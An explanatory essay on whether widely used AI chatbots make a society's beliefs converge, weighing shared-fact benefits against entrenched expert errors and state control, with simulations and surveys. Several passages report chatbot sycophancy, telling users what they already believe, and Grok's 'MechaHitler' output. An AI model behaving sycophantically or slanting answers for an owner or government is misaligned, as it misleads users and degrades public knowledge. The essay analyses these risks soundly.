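# When AI gives everyone the same wrong picture: shared beliefs, expert errors and state control

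## How a few AI systems could give a society one picture of reality

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on language models, as do the summaries now shown above many web search results. People ask them all sorts of questions, from the side effects of a medicine to the result of yesterday's vote, and usually get a single written answer instead of the page of links a search engine used to offer. More than a billion people use these systems, and most of those people use ones built by a handful of companies.

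This makes epistemic convergence possible, meaning that people's beliefs about what is true become more alike. A country where everyone comes to hold the same view of a vaccine has converged, whether or not that view is correct. For AI to cause this, rival systems have to give similar answers, a great many people have to ask them, and those people have to believe the answers. The way companies build the systems gives reason to expect similar answers.

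### From a question to an answer

Eye doctors generally say that reading in dim light tires the eyes but does no lasting harm. Many people, however, grew up being warned that it damages their eyes.

A model's answer begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Engineers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which (in natural logarithms) is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for 1%. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up what it says about eyesight from patterns in how sentences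 about reading in dim light tend to continue, not from facts that someone typed in. Those patterns include both the grandmother's warning and the optometrist's correction.

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. This largely explains why rival models resemble each other. Two companies that train on the same text are aiming at the same target, however different their engineering. Their text does overlap, and the closer each company comes to collecting everything, the less their collections can differ. A commentary in UnHerd describes AI as "trained on practically the entire corpus of human writing", which is an exaggeration, since plenty of writing is unpublished, behind paywalls, or in languages with little presence on the web. The collections also differ in some ways because Google owns YouTube, xAI has the posts on X, and publishers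 license their archives to some companies and sue others. But the newer parts of the web contain a lot of text that earlier models wrote, which gives the next models another source in common.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and is not much good at answering questions. Given the question about dim light, it may produce five more questions, as though continuing a quiz. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses and what tone it takes. Staff write sample answers for it to imitate. People, or other models working from written guidelines, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the training program makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. At this stage the model becomes more likely to give the eye doctors' view than the grandmother's warning, because graders tend to prefer an answer that a reference work would support.

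Companies could reward different things in post-training, but they reward similar ones, largely because of their customers. Eric Levitz argued in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that law firms will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong, even if it is entertaining. Much the same is true of banks and consultancies. Each company therefore has a reason to train its model to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones, and the usual marks of reliability (an academic journal, an established newspaper, a health agency) don't change much from one company to the next. Post-training also has a common side effect that works against convergence. Graders tend to like answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. Two rival models can both be sycophantic and still give their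 users different answers.

When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the model first receives a system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions. It includes details such as today's date, how long answers should be, which tools are available and perhaps how to handle contested political topics. System prompts do less than pretraining or post-training to make rival models alike, because each company writes its own, although many contain similar instructions (be helpful, be balanced, don't take sides). They have a stronger effect within a single product, where one set of instructions can reach every user and the company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. One product can also suddenly diverge from the others. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after a misguided update in July 2025, as Levitz recalls in Vox, but no rival chatbot did the same.

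For recent events or precise details, many chatbots use retrieval, which means looking up documents, usually by web search, before answering. The model writes a search query, the software gives it passages from the pages a search engine returns, and the model uses them to write an answer, often with links. Information about anything that happened after pretraining ended has to come from retrieval or from the user. Few companies maintain an index of the whole web, and search engines rank many of the same well-known sites highly, so rival chatbots that send similar queries will often get overlapping pages. If a prominent page about dim light is wrong, several chatbots can repeat its error at the same time, as can an ordinary search. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, describes Google Search users adopting "one seamless search experience" that joins AI Overviews, the summaries above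 the results, to AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot.

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so its wording varies from one user to the next. But if 97% of the probability is on answers that amount to "no lasting damage", nearly everyone who asks will get that message in some form.

### How many people ask

OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in December 2026 by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February 2025 the figure was about 400 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), so it has tripled in under two years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo,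 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). These totals can't meaningfully be added or ranked, because OpenAI's is weekly and Google's is monthly, many people use both, and a person who asks one question counts the same as a person who asks fifty a day.

Shares of traffic are a better measure of concentration. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore of how prompts in the United States were divided among seven AI assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Two companies therefore handled 80% of the prompts in June, down from 87% in January. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error, so these numbers are rough. They do show users spreading out from one dominant chatbot, but that would make people's information more varied only if the other chatbots give different answers.

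The number of AI brands also doesn't show how many different models people are using. Since 9 October 2026, everyone with a free Gemini account has had access to only one model, Flash-Lite. Other companies build Google's models into products under their own names. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's developer interfaces reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the level a year earlier. Much of that traffic is presumably code and office work, so it doesn't measure how many factual questions people ask.

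The best recent data on what people use chatbots for come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily. About four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. Some 44% of adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while about one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts overall use in 2024 at 33%, but Pew has since changed the wording of its question, so the size of the rise is approximate.

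AI search summaries reach more people than chatbots do. Six in ten adults told Pew they read them, and another one in ten were not sure. Since only about half of adults use a chatbot, at least roughly one in ten reads AI answers without using a chatbot.

These numbers are large, but they fall short of a whole society relying on one source. In the 1960s, according to Vox, roughly 90% of American viewers on any given evening were watching one of three networks' newscasts. Nothing in the Pew survey comes close to that for news. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, and about seven in ten non-users of all ages think they are unlikely to start within a year. However, the survey is ten months old, and ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users worldwide when Pew carried it out. The share of Americans who look things up this way is probably higher now. Many of the beliefs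 at stake also concern subjects other than news, such as health, law, money and history.

### Agreement, accuracy and correctability

Arguments about convergence often fail to distinguish between agreement, accuracy and correctability in a society's beliefs. People agree when they believe the same thing. Their beliefs are accurate when true, and correctable when somebody would find an error and fix it.

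Suppose a pharmacy closes at four o'clock on Sundays, but everyone on a nearby street thinks it closes at six because they all looked at the same outdated online listing. None of them ever needs medicine late on a Sunday, so they never find out, and they go on agreeing about the wrong time.

Or perhaps they go by memory. A few think four, some think five, some think six, and they never compare notes. The few are right, so there is some accuracy on the street, without agreement, and if the pharmacy changed its hours the people who are right today would carry on believing in four o'clock. (If everybody were right they would have to agree, because there is only one closing time. Everybody can agree and be wrong.)

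Suppose each household on a street has a different wrong idea of the local pharmacy's Sunday hours. The neighbors share a group chat, and someone always goes to the pharmacy on Sunday evening. The households disagree and are all wrong at first, but they can correct their mistakes because whoever goes can tell the others the real hours. By Monday they will probably agree on the right hours.

Disagreement often prompts people to correct mistakes. Two neighbours who remember different hours for a pharmacy will ring to check, but they have no reason to if they remember the same hours. So more agreement can make people less able to correct their beliefs, even when the shared belief happens to be true, because they stop checking what nobody disputes.

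The same holds for a careful person who asks two chatbots. Suppose each is wrong on one yes-or-no question in ten. If their errors are independent, then out of a hundred questions they are both wrong on one and contradict each other on eighteen, and each contradiction is a reason to look further. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, they never contradict each other, and the user gets a false answer with a false confirmation on ten questions in a hundred, even though each chatbot is as accurate as before. Mistakes that tend to occur on the same questions are called correlated errors, and they make a second opinion less likely to reveal a mistake in the first. Overlapping training text, similar post-training and the same search results can all cause them.

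Some errors come to light whatever people believe. If an AI system wrongly says that a pharmacy is open at five o'clock, anyone who goes there then will find the door locked. But everyday experience won't expose an error about the effect of a diet over thirty years or the causes of a war. Such an error is corrected only if someone doubts the common answer and takes the trouble to test it.

### The risk

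Levitz is fairly hopeful in Vox about what AI will do to public debate, but one of his doubts is that it could breed "the bad kind of consensus", a shared picture that is "systematically flawed". At worst, he writes, an authoritarian government could program the major AI platforms to endorse the stories that keep it in power. A less drastic risk is that consensus could make "technocrats' honest mistakes harder to detect or remedy". His precedent is the television networks of the 1960s, which relied heavily on officials and credentialed experts. They helped to produce broad agreement about basic facts but also, in his account, helped the US government wage a war based on lies.

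State control and expert error differ in who knows the truth. When a government plants a false story, some of its own officials know it is false, as do witnesses at home and reporters abroad. The difficulty is getting the truth past the people who control the AI systems' answers. When experts make an honest mistake, perhaps nobody knows the truth yet. The models pass on the best available view, as their makers trained them to, and no one involved has done anything wrong. The loss, if there is one, is that a few stubborn people stop looking when they would otherwise have gone on. A society could suffer that loss even if its beliefs became more accurate overall, so a high accuracy score doesn't rule it out.

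The writers Dylan Matthews and Dan Williams argue that convergence would probably be good, because it would draw a divided public back towards common facts and expert knowledge. Critics answer that it would entrench any mistakes the experts and the models share. Others worry most about governments controlling the answers. Still others doubt that convergence will happen, because a chatbot that adapts to each user could divide people more than social media did.

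## The case that a shared picture is a gain

On 7 January 2026 an immigration agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good as she drove her SUV in Minneapolis. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, claimed that she had "tried to run people over". People on X asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the video and witness accounts showed otherwise. When someone asked whether Ross had good grounds for using lethal force, Grok said he did not. Many conservatives reading the thread were unhappy.

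Matthews builds a theory on this exchange in *Pro-social media*. He reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers to the same questions, with perhaps a few more caveats. Musk had the motive and the means to make Grok support him, but it still gave the same answer as its rivals. Matthews attributes this to overlap in the models' pretraining, and thinks they are unlikely to disagree about something as basic as what a picture shows. This is an easy case, though, because anyone could watch the video. The models' agreement about where a car was heading is weak evidence that they agree on what a tariff does to wages.

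People on X now use Grok this way all the time. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that in a single day, one user asked Grok whether heating and cooling firms mark up refrigerant by 1,000% or more (true) and whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030 (false).

### Converging and diverging media

Matthews calls a communication technology "converging" if its spread brings people's pictures of reality closer together, and "diverging" if its spread drives them apart. A diverging technology usually does this by giving people more varied accounts of the facts than they had before.

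Matthews's classic example of divergence is the printing press. It let Lutherans spread their ideas in bulk, which earlier heretics such as the Hussites and the Lollards couldn't do. He also cites a slower effect described by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. When scribes copied every book by hand, most of their effort went into preserving what Europe already knew. Printing let scholars compare texts that no twelfth-century monk could have put side by side, and see where they contradicted each other. The Catholic Church eventually caught up with the Lutherans' presses, but it couldn't undo this change in scholarship.

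Comparing texts also lets scholars catch a copyist's mistake or a forgery, so a medium can push people's beliefs further apart and still leave them better informed. Matthews's theory concerns only how far apart those beliefs are.

His modern diverging medium is social media, where software picks out for each user the version of events most likely to hold that user's attention. His converging medium is American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, research by the ratings company Nielsen found that 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to a newscast on NBC, ABC or CBS. By the mid-1970s it was 75%. (The figure leaves out every set that was switched off, so the looser version in Vox overstates the audience.)

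Matthews argues that a network had little to gain by being different when there were only three channels. Suppose that out of 100 viewers, 70 want a mainstream newscast, 15 a conservative one and 15 a liberal one. Three networks that split the mainstream audience get about 23 viewers each, so none would gain by switching to an audience of 15. With five channels, each gets only 14 mainstream viewers, and one would do better by serving the 15 conservatives instead. Cable television brought far more than five channels. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, counts 82 national cable networks in the United States in 1992 and 174 in 1998.

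There are also few AI companies, but while a network could broadcast only one newscast at a time, a chatbot can give every user a different answer at almost no extra cost. Matthews's prediction therefore depends on how the models behave by default. He writes that they behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. Someone who runs twenty coding agents with customised instructions can make a model behave very differently from usual, but very few people do that. By OpenAI's own count, about half of ChatGPT use is people simply asking something.

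Matthews hopes a shared picture of the world will ease some of the worries of the social media era, such as radicalisation and the difficulty of running a democracy whose citizens share few facts. People who agree about what happened can still disagree about what to do, and their dissent may even have more effect. Matthews thinks the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite's opposition to the Vietnam War mattered because so much of the country shared one picture of the world.

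### Influence moving back to experts

Matthews is mainly interested in how similar people's beliefs become, while Dan Williams is mainly interested in whose beliefs they come to resemble. Williams, a British philosopher, published "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" on 3 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with the word "technocratising", which means shifting influence over public opinion back towards experts. Matthews quotes Williams on technocratising, and Williams takes up Matthews's idea of convergence, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had reached the same view independently.

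In a passage quoted by Roper (2026) in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams argues that social media helped populists by "exposing voters to widespread non-elite perspectives" that editors and broadcasters had kept out, and by making it easier to organise around them, rather than by brainwashing people with fake news. These perspectives included xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science. Likes and reposts also encouraged what he calls audience capture, in which commentators drift towards whatever their followers reward.

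A chatbot has no followers to please, and Williams thinks its maker is trying to sell expert-level answers. He also thinks the chatbot has advantages over the experts whose views it passes on. It can answer one person's peculiar question about vaccines at once, address each doubt in turn and stay polite throughout, while a human expert rarely has the time and may well be condescending.

Williams compares this with a 1920s proposal by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for anyone to understand at first hand, and wanted "intelligence bureaus" whose staff would assemble the facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and officials. In Williams's account, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Western countries built something like this after the Second World War out of civil services, science agencies and professional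 journalism. He says social media broke it up and commercial chatbots are now restoring it, although their makers are after profit and never set out to carry out Lippmann's plan.

The comparison leaves out that Lippmann's bureaus were meant in large part to collect facts. A chatbot mostly passes on facts that statisticians, scientists and reporters have collected. Chatbots also take revenue from some news organisations. Levitz warns in Vox that these organisations will produce fewer verified reports as a result, which would leave the models with less to pass on.

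Influence also passes to whoever runs the model. Roper admires Williams's essay but objects that society has "just swapped media ownership for ownership by AI technocrats", and that these owners have no interest in speaking truth to power.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that experts will lose authority as AI reduces their "intellectual market power". His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by pointing to his credentials. Page's argument can be reconciled with Williams. A patient who checks Raoult's claim with a chatbot is likely to hear what most other specialists think of it, so the individual expert loses authority and the profession's majority view gains it, which would be unwelcome only when the individual expert is right.

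*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) extends the same reasoning to politicians, suggesting that citizens could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. People on X did something close to this with Musk's claim about Good.

### Customers who pay for accuracy

Williams and Levitz both give a commercial reason to expect good answers from AI. A social media company sells its users' attention, so it profits as much from a falsehood that holds their attention as from a truth that does. An AI company mainly sells useful work, so it loses customers when its AI makes errors. Williams adds that dangerous or plainly false answers expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation.

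This helps the public only if the accuracy that businesses pay for also reaches everyone else. Levitz thinks it will, because he considers it hard to add a little political bias to a model without making it less useful for work. A company could in principle build a model that is careful with case law but tells people at home whatever suits their politics. His evidence that this is hard is a single case, Musk's trouble with Grok in 2025, and that attempt was clumsy.

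The benefit may not spread so easily. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it. Free users of Gemini get Flash-Lite, a smaller model than the ones Google sells to businesses. Paying customers also complain only about the mistakes they notice, mostly in their own line of work. A law firm will check the citations in a brief but has no reason to check what the same model says about the causes of inflation.

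Advertising could weaken the incentive further. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, note that OpenAI began showing adverts to free ChatGPT users in early 2026 and within six weeks was earning over $100 million a year from the adverts, at an annualised rate. OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel think adverts can do harm even if that promise is kept, because when a company's income depends on how long people stay, its staff will keep choosing designs that make people stay, and telling people they are wrong seldom does. They argue that Facebook's staff polarised its users in this way without meaning to.

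A hundred million dollars was still small compared with the $2.4 billion a year that ten million subscribers would bring in at $20 a month. So the commercial argument may describe these companies fairly well now, but it may become less true as adverts pay for more of the free service.

The hope is older than these adverts. In *Might AI possibly boost social trust?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that there would be a variety of models, some of them open source, and that people could use them to get "the kinds of answers they want". He was still hopeful, because users who wanted objectivity would be able to get it. On his account, the outcome depends on how many people want objectivity.

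### An adviser with no audience

The other main argument is that people find it easier to accept correction from a chatbot because less pride is at stake. Levitz writes that giving way to another person can feel like admitting to being less intelligent, and that it feels worse when others are watching. Chatbot conversations are generally private, and nobody competes with a chatbot for status, so someone can ask the same question six times and lose the argument without embarrassment. He cites a 2024 study in which believers in conspiracy theories durably changed their views after debating a chatbot.

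Brady and Finkel accept such results but note that the researchers had designed those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, and sycophancy makes it more likely to agree with users.

Grok's correction of Musk doesn't support this argument either. Grok replied in public, so anyone it contradicted had an audience, and Matthews describes annoyance afterwards. Public correction might settle an argument for onlookers, and private advice might change the mind of the person who asked, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. Even a private change of mind may not last once the person talks to friends. MediaCat UK's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* argues that people still negotiate identity and belonging on social media, and a chatbot can't give them that.

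### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

On 28 March 2026 the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the idea in a Financial Times article headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". He used the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of Americans' political opinions with tens of thousands of responses on policy and social questions.

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes the method critically in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users. He gave half of these simulated users opinions taken from the survey and gave the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. To work out where a user ended up, he averaged the user's starting opinion with the chatbot's response, counting the starting opinion for 80% and the response for 20%:

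new opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response

The chatbots nudged people with strong views towards the middle. According to Hvylya, Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled about equally hard towards the centre-left.

Much of the convergence comes from the formula. If one user is at 1 and another at 9 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a chatbot at 5 moves them to 1.8 and 8.2, shrinking the gap between them from 8 to 6.4. An extremist chatbot at 10 moves them to 2.8 and 9.2, which also leaves a gap of 6.4. Any chatbot that gives both users the same answer closes a fifth of the gap, because the formula gives its answer a fifth of the weight. The simulation can't show that people converge, because it assumes that they move toward the chatbot's answer.

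Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% figure by citing a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested models instructed to persuade, and found nothing close to a uniform 20% shift towards whatever a chatbot says by default. The simulation also leaves out whether an effect lasts and whether people raise politics with chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes of opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

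The models' own answers are more informative. They were closer to the middle of American opinion than the views of people with strong opinions, and even Grok's were. But models on different sides of the middle can also move people apart. If Grok is at 6 on the scale and ChatGPT is at 4, a Grok user and a ChatGPT user who both start at 5 end up at 5.2 and 4.8.

The middle of public opinion can also differ from expert opinion. Burn-Murdoch expects chatbots to move people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances", but they can't do both on questions where most specialists hold a view that few voters share.

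### The price of the old consensus

People who hold the hopeful view acknowledge several doubts about it. Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says his own extensive use of chatbots persuades him most. He is a philosopher, and his conversations are a poor sample of everyone's. He also grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce epistemic diversity, the range of different claims about the world that people hold or can reach. Matthews subtitled his essay "one cheer for LLMs" and says sycophancy is his biggest reservation.

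Matthews also acknowledges television's faults. Charles Ponce de Leon, whose history he quotes, wrote that the networks' dependence on officials made it look as though everyone important held much the same views. Moments like Cronkite's on Vietnam were rare. Matthews thinks a 1961 incident was more typical, when CBS head William Paley dismissed correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South.

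Mihm, a historian at the University of Georgia, writes in his September 2026 column that AI is already promoting consensus, "for better or worse". He likens a chatbot's reassuring summary to a digital version of Walter Cronkite, the news anchor who ended his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". He thinks the old broadcasts were effective against polarisation but also pushed dissident voices to the margins. Because models favour the most likely answer, he expects them to favour conventional wisdom over minority views, and he warns of a new kind of groupthink.

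The television consensus could change. Within a few years, to his annoyance, Smith could say the same things about civil disobedience on air, because the mood of the country and the news organisations had shifted. A chatbot that gives the mainstream view would probably follow a shift like that once it had happened, but it is harder to see how it would help start one.

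## The case that a shared picture entrenches errors

Suppose 101 people in a town have to judge whether an old bridge can carry lorries. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often the majority of such a group is right. A correct majority needs at least 51 people, so the chance is

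P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. This comes to about 98%. On average about 61 people are right, and the number rarely falls ten below that.

The town then gets a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and everybody adopts its answers. Each person's chance of being right rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because 101 copies of one answer are no more reliable than the original. The majority's errors increase from about 20 to 100 per thousand questions.

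When the chatbot is wrong, nobody has the right answer, whereas more than 40 of the 101 people nearly always had it when the old majority was wrong. Nobody has a reason to go back to their own judgement, because they would be wrong four times as often.

This argument depends on people being right more often than not. If each person had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and the chatbot would be a great help. Many people grew up with the same warning about reading in dim light, so a vote on that might well go against the eye doctors. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to trust a crowd when most people have learned the same mistake, as with the popular errors that Williams hopes chatbots will correct.

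### Opinions that overlap

People who tend to make the same mistakes are worth less as a crowd. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average of n people's opinions is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If people's errors are independent, the average of n opinions has 1/n of the variance of one person's opinion. A correlation of r between their errors raises that fraction to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and its reciprocal is the effective number of independent opinions. With r = 0.2, the 101 townspeople count as 101/21, or about 4.8 independent people. A million people would count as just under 5, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

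People's errors were never independent, which weakens the story about the bridge. They went to the same schools and read the same newspapers, and in the 1960s most of them watched one of three newscasts. If r was already 0.2 before the chatbot arrived, the town's majority was about as accurate as a majority of five independent people, which is right only 68% of the time. Adopting a source that is right 90% of the time would then be a large improvement. A correlation of only about 0.015 would bring the majority of 101 people down to the chatbot's level. So adopting one good source makes a society less accurate only if its members' errors were almost entirely independent before, which isn't true of any real society.

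The loss of dissent is harder to dismiss. Even at r = 0.2, when most of the town is wrong about a bridge, some people usually disagree. Suppose arguing with them corrects half of the town's remaining mistakes each year. The share of wrong answers then falls from 32% to 16% after one year and 8% after two, while the share among people who all copy the chatbot stays at 10% until somebody corrects the chatbot. I have no evidence for that rate of correction, and if it were much lower, the people who copy the chatbot would have fewer wrong answers for years.

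The argument so far is arithmetic based on assumptions. How often rival chatbots make the same errors, and how well dissent corrects experts, are empirical questions. The arithmetic also assumes that people can't choose where they get their information.

### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates how AI might narrow what a society knows, and the people in its simulation do have a choice. Andrew Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is available and worth having. If nobody thinks an archive is worth visiting, its contents are effectively lost. He suggests that astronomers might have returned sooner to the idea that the earth goes round the sun if earlier generations had not neglected the works of Aristarchus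 of Samos, who proposed it in the third century BCE.

Peterson represents all knowledge of a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from an AI system, or do nothing. The full-price draw stands for something like reading a book, and the AI draw stands for reading a two-paragraph summary. AI draws come only from the middle of the curve, by default within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre.

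The public's knowledge is a smoothed curve through the latest 100 draws. People get a larger reward the further their draw moves this curve towards the true one, so the reward for rare knowledge grows as it becomes scarcer. They can't tell in advance what a draw will be worth, so they estimate this from the rewards for each kind of draw in earlier rounds. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, takes the public curve it inherits to be the whole of the subject, and searches within those limits.

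Peterson measures the gap between the public curve and the true one on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When AI draws cost the same as others, the gap ends up at 0.09. It is 0.22 when they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they are half price. In the simulation, cheaper access to true information left the public with a less complete picture, even though every person was trying to profit by improving it.

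The result depends on the model's settings. The damage is smaller if people learn more quickly what rare knowledge is worth, because they go back to drawing on the full range of knowledge. The effect is minimal if the AI system leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the centre. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but the loss doesn't grow over time, so the collapse depends on newcomers misjudging how much there is to know. Peterson notes that "generations" need not be human. Information can pass through several in an afternoon when one AI system summarises an article by another that drew on an AI-edited encyclopedia page.

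The default setting is severe, since more than 40% of the true curve lies outside the range the AI system draws from. Peterson calls the curve "simply a metaphor", and there is no obvious way to tell where a real chatbot would fall on it. His AI system also never gives a false answer. The simulation models people losing touch with true knowledge, which supports the charge of entrenching errors only where that knowledge would have exposed an error.

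He also ran a small test on real systems, asking four language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, what philosophers think human well-being depends on. He used five versions of the question. Aristotle came up 4,779 times in the answers, and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times under his two names. Asking for "diverse" philosophers made little difference, but asking for philosophers from a named region made the answers much more varied. This suggests that the models contained the rarer knowledge but seldom included it in answers to people who didn't know what to ask for.

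In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. It was probably the source of an alarming article about knowledge collapse, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), which the technology site TechRadar ran on 2 October 2026, six days after the University of Copenhagen publicised the study. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 language models, broke the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped together the claims that meant the same thing. They measured variety by calculating how many equally common claims would give the same variety as each set of texts. The number averaged 2,621 per topic for GPT-5, the most varied system they tested, and 3,110 for the top Google results, up to 40 pages on each topic.

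Search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) misreports this as GPT-5 being at least 18.7% less varied than Google, when the two averages put it about 16% below. Wright and colleagues consider their gap a minimum, because the method understates the variety of search. But they also found that variety had risen substantially over three years, rather than collapsed, in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. Retrieval raised variety further. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

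These observations support Peterson's assumption that AI answers come from a narrower range, but they don't show that people's knowledge is narrowing. Few people read forty web pages on a topic, so someone who switches from reading the first search result to asking a chatbot may meet more claims than before. The comparison suits a whole population better, because its members read many different pages between them. A chatbot that made up a new falsehood for every user would also score very well, because the measure tracks variety rather than accuracy.

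The study found that for five of the eight countries compared, the models' claims about local people and events matched the English Wikipedia significantly more closely than the local-language one. The reverse was true for none of the countries. If English accounts of a foreign war share a mistake, people who ask in English are less likely to get the local version that would contradict it.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

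Retrieval adds variety only if web pages are varied, and people now write many of those pages with help from chatbots. A chatbot gives an answer, users repeat it in articles and posts, and the next model, trained on those texts, becomes more likely to give the same answer.

The loop is easy to spot in its crudest form. Peterson reproduces an experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a small language model on text that the previous version had written. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. No company would release such a model, but a loop that only makes a common opinion somewhat more common would be much harder to notice.

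The loop doesn't require a new model, since a chatbot with web search can retrieve an article the day after it appears. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes up the list in their own words. AI-text detectors would classify the article as human-written, which it is, but the chatbot chose the films. Journalists who all read the same top Google results have long produced something similar, but chatbots make such articles much easier to write.

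*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, defines lock-in as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population. The paper derives lock-in in a mathematical model of people who update their beliefs on evidence. Its two causes are this loop and people's excessive trust in the loop's output.

A much cruder example than theirs shows how the two work together. Each year 100 people measure the height of a hill and pool their results with those of earlier years. If they weigh the years equally, the first year's measurements make up half of the estimate after two years and 1% after a hundred, so an early error gradually disappears. But if a chatbot learns the pooled estimate and people mistake its answer for separate evidence, they count the old estimate twice each year before adding the new measurements. The new measurements get a weight of 1/3 in the second year,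 1/7 in the third and 1/15 in the fourth. Even after many years, about half of the estimate still comes from the first year, a quarter from the second and an eighth from the third. If the first year's instrument read ten metres too high, the estimate will stay about five metres too high for ever, while people grow more certain of it every year.

The harm in this example comes from treating the chatbot's answer as a second opinion when it only repeats the old estimate. The chatbot adds no error of its own, and nobody lies. People who knew where the answer came from could avoid the harm by counting the old estimate only once. The example is extreme, because a real model would also learn from the new measurements if somebody published them, and its makers can choose what to train it on.

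Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop and found that the variety of knowledge and values fell well before beliefs locked in, so this loss could serve as an early warning. In WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they found drops in the variety of concepts that coincided with the release of new model versions. They say this partially supports the hypothesis, but I think it is weaker evidence of lock-in than that. A new version can change who uses a chatbot, what they use it for and how it phrases things, and any of these could reduce variety without anyone coming to believe something false. The lock-in of false beliefs has been derived and simulated, but the real conversations show only a loss of variety.

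Retraining may also matter less than the loop suggests. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writing style mathematically. Each writer ends up with a mixture of their preferred style and the LLM's, much as Burn-Murdoch's simulated users mixed their opinions with a chatbot's. In both cases, if two people give the LLM the same weight, the gap between them shrinks by the same proportion whatever the LLM produces.

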